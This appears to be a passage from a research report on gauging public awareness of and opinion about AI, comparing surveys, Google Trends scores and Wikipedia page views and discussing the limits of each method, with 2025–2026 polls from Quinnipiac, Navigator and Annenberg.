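Surveys alone allow a rough comparison between public awareness of a law and of a product. *ChatGPT is Widely Known Across Europe*, from the Central European digital media research centre CEDMO, reports that about 80% of people in nine countries knew of ChatGPT by the end of 2025. Awareness was particularly high in Germany. Forsa's figure for the AI Act was at most 28%, so awareness of the chatbot was roughly three times as high as awareness of the law that regulates it.

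The two surveys took place about a year apart and used different questions, so the exact ratio means little. But the gap is too wide for those differences to explain. About 63% of the people CEDMO surveyed had tried ChatGPT, and people can learn about a product from a colleague or a homework assignment without reading any news. They have few such ways to learn about a law, so an equal number of articles about each would be a poor reason to expect equal awareness.

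### Google Trends

Search data could make such comparisons day by day. Google Trends estimates how common a search was in a given place and period, using a sample of Google searches. It gives a score and not a number of searches:

Score = 100 × share of all searches on that day / highest daily share in the request

The busiest day in any request therefore scores 100, however few people were searching. Suppose a new AI law reaches 2 searches per million on its busiest day and a new chatbot reaches 400. Each peaks at 100 when looked up separately, but when they are looked up together, the chatbot peaks at 100 and the law at 0.5, which Google displays as less than 1.

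A researcher can get a better estimate by adding a third term of middling popularity. If that term peaks at 20 searches per million, it scores 5 beside the chatbot, and the law scores 10 beside the third term. The law's score on the chatbot's scale is therefore 10% of 5, or 0.5, which means the chatbot attracted about 200 times as many searches as the law. Because the scores are rounded to whole numbers, the true ratio could be anywhere from 173 to 234, and sampling adds more error.

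That sampling is a bigger problem for obscure subjects. The same request on another day can return different scores, and a term with too few searches gets a zero. A zero for a company's safety policy may mean only that the sample was too small to pick up searches for it. Averaging several downloads helps with the varying scores but not with the zeros.

The score also depends on the period requested. If searches for a law peak at its adoption and the researcher later extends the chart to include a bigger peak, every earlier score falls, even though the number of searches in those months has not changed. Because the score is based on a share of all searches, the same number of searches for the law also scores lower on a day when total searches are unusually high, such as an election day.

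Ambiguous names cause the same problem in search data as in news databases. Google offers "topics" that group different wordings and languages, so a German searching for "KI-Verordnung" could count towards the same topic as an English speaker searching for "AI Act". Researchers can't see exactly which searches a topic includes. They also can't see who is searching, so they can't distinguish a compliance officer who looks up a deadline ten times a month from ten curious voters. Search data also leaves out the questions people now ask chatbots.

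### Wikipedia page views

Wikipedia publishes how many times people open each article, by day and language edition, going back to 2015. These are actual counts, so the figures for a law and a chatbot can be compared without rescaling. However, they count page loads, so a student who opens an article five times adds five to the total.

The counts have their own errors. Wikipedia separates known automated visits from human ones, but some automated visits are still counted as human. If editors rename an article, its earlier views remain under the old title. A link from Wikipedia's front page can send thousands of visitors to an article they weren't looking for. A new law may have no article for the first few days. A company's safety policy may never get one, in which case any interest in it can't be separated from other views of the company's page.

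Traffic to the whole site can also change, for example if search engines and chatbots answer more questions themselves. Dividing a page's views by the edition's total corrects for this, just as dividing article counts by the size of a news corpus corrects for changes in the corpus.

Page views are mainly useful for detecting attention far too small to show up in a poll. If the English article on an AI law usually gets 500 views a day and gets 6,000 on the day of the final vote, the twelvefold rise is unmistakable. But even if all 5,500 extra views came from different American adults, those people would make up about 0.002% of the adult population, and a poll of 1,000 people would be unlikely to include any of them. Page views can also miss attention that a poll would detect, because someone who understood the story from the evening news has no reason to look it up.

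### Opinion and coverage over time

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have estimated how much, or how quickly, public concern about AI rises when AI news increases. The closest is *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares Swiss surveys from 2022 and 2023. Acceptance of AI fell between the two surveys, and respondents wanted more human control over decisions such as medical diagnosis. The researchers show that Swiss outlets reported extensively on AI in that period and think the coverage probably played a major role, but they leave its analysis to future work.

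Two surveys cannot show a lag, because they measure only one change. ChatGPT was released between the surveys and many people tried it, so they may have learned about its mistakes first-hand. The researchers suggest that differences in news framing could partly explain why opinion moved differently in Switzerland's language regions. Comparing the regions is promising, but there are only a few of them.

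*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes, states more confidently that changes in the tone of news influence the public. Its main long-term evidence is a study of three decades of *The New York Times*, which found that coverage grew more critical but can't show what readers thought. The review also cites a 2024 American survey suggesting that AI news can produce trust and fear at once, so an increase in articles may not predict which way opinion will move.

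A better study is hard to do with the available polls. Gallup asks its question every month, but its technology category stays near zero, which leaves almost no variation to compare with the news. Questions whose answers vary more are usually asked months apart. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share who thought it would do more good fell by 4 points, and the share with no opinion fell by 7.

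The 11-point rise could have happened in any of the 11 months between the polls, so it fits almost any pattern of coverage. Opinion hardened without people feeling better informed, as the share who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI went from 47% to 45% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Experience at work could partly explain the shift. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, 7 points more than a year earlier.

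Navigator's polls are closer together in time and show a change in the opposite direction. In September 2026, 42% of people had a favorable view of AI and 51% an unfavorable one. By early October, 46% were favorable and 45% unfavorable, although AI leaders had spent part of September calling for a slowdown and warnings about the technology had increased. This suggests that alarming news does not simply make people more hostile to AI.

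One explanation is that the warnings had already lowered the September figures and their effect was wearing off. Republicans' net favorability was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October, which looks like a temporary dip. Another is that the president's summit improved Republicans' opinion of AI, though most people had heard little about the summit. A third is chance. Navigator usually polls about 1,000 registered voters, according to Navigator Research's *Authoritarianism Under Trump* (2026), and two polls of that size can differ by about 8 points in net favorability even if opinion hasn't changed. The overall shift was 10 points. Navigator also reports a 22-point shift among men aged 55 and over, but if the sample had 200 of them, chance alone could produce a shift of about 19 points.

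The Annenberg surveys measure change most reliably because they mostly questioned the same people each time. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer 2026, an increase with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 17 points. Over the same months, the share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%, and the rise in support for more regulation was too small to distinguish from chance. The total amount of AI news would therefore have been a poor guide to what was changing. Local building plans, electricity bills and reports of both could each have turned people against data centres, and the spring survey may have made some respondents pay more attention to the subject.
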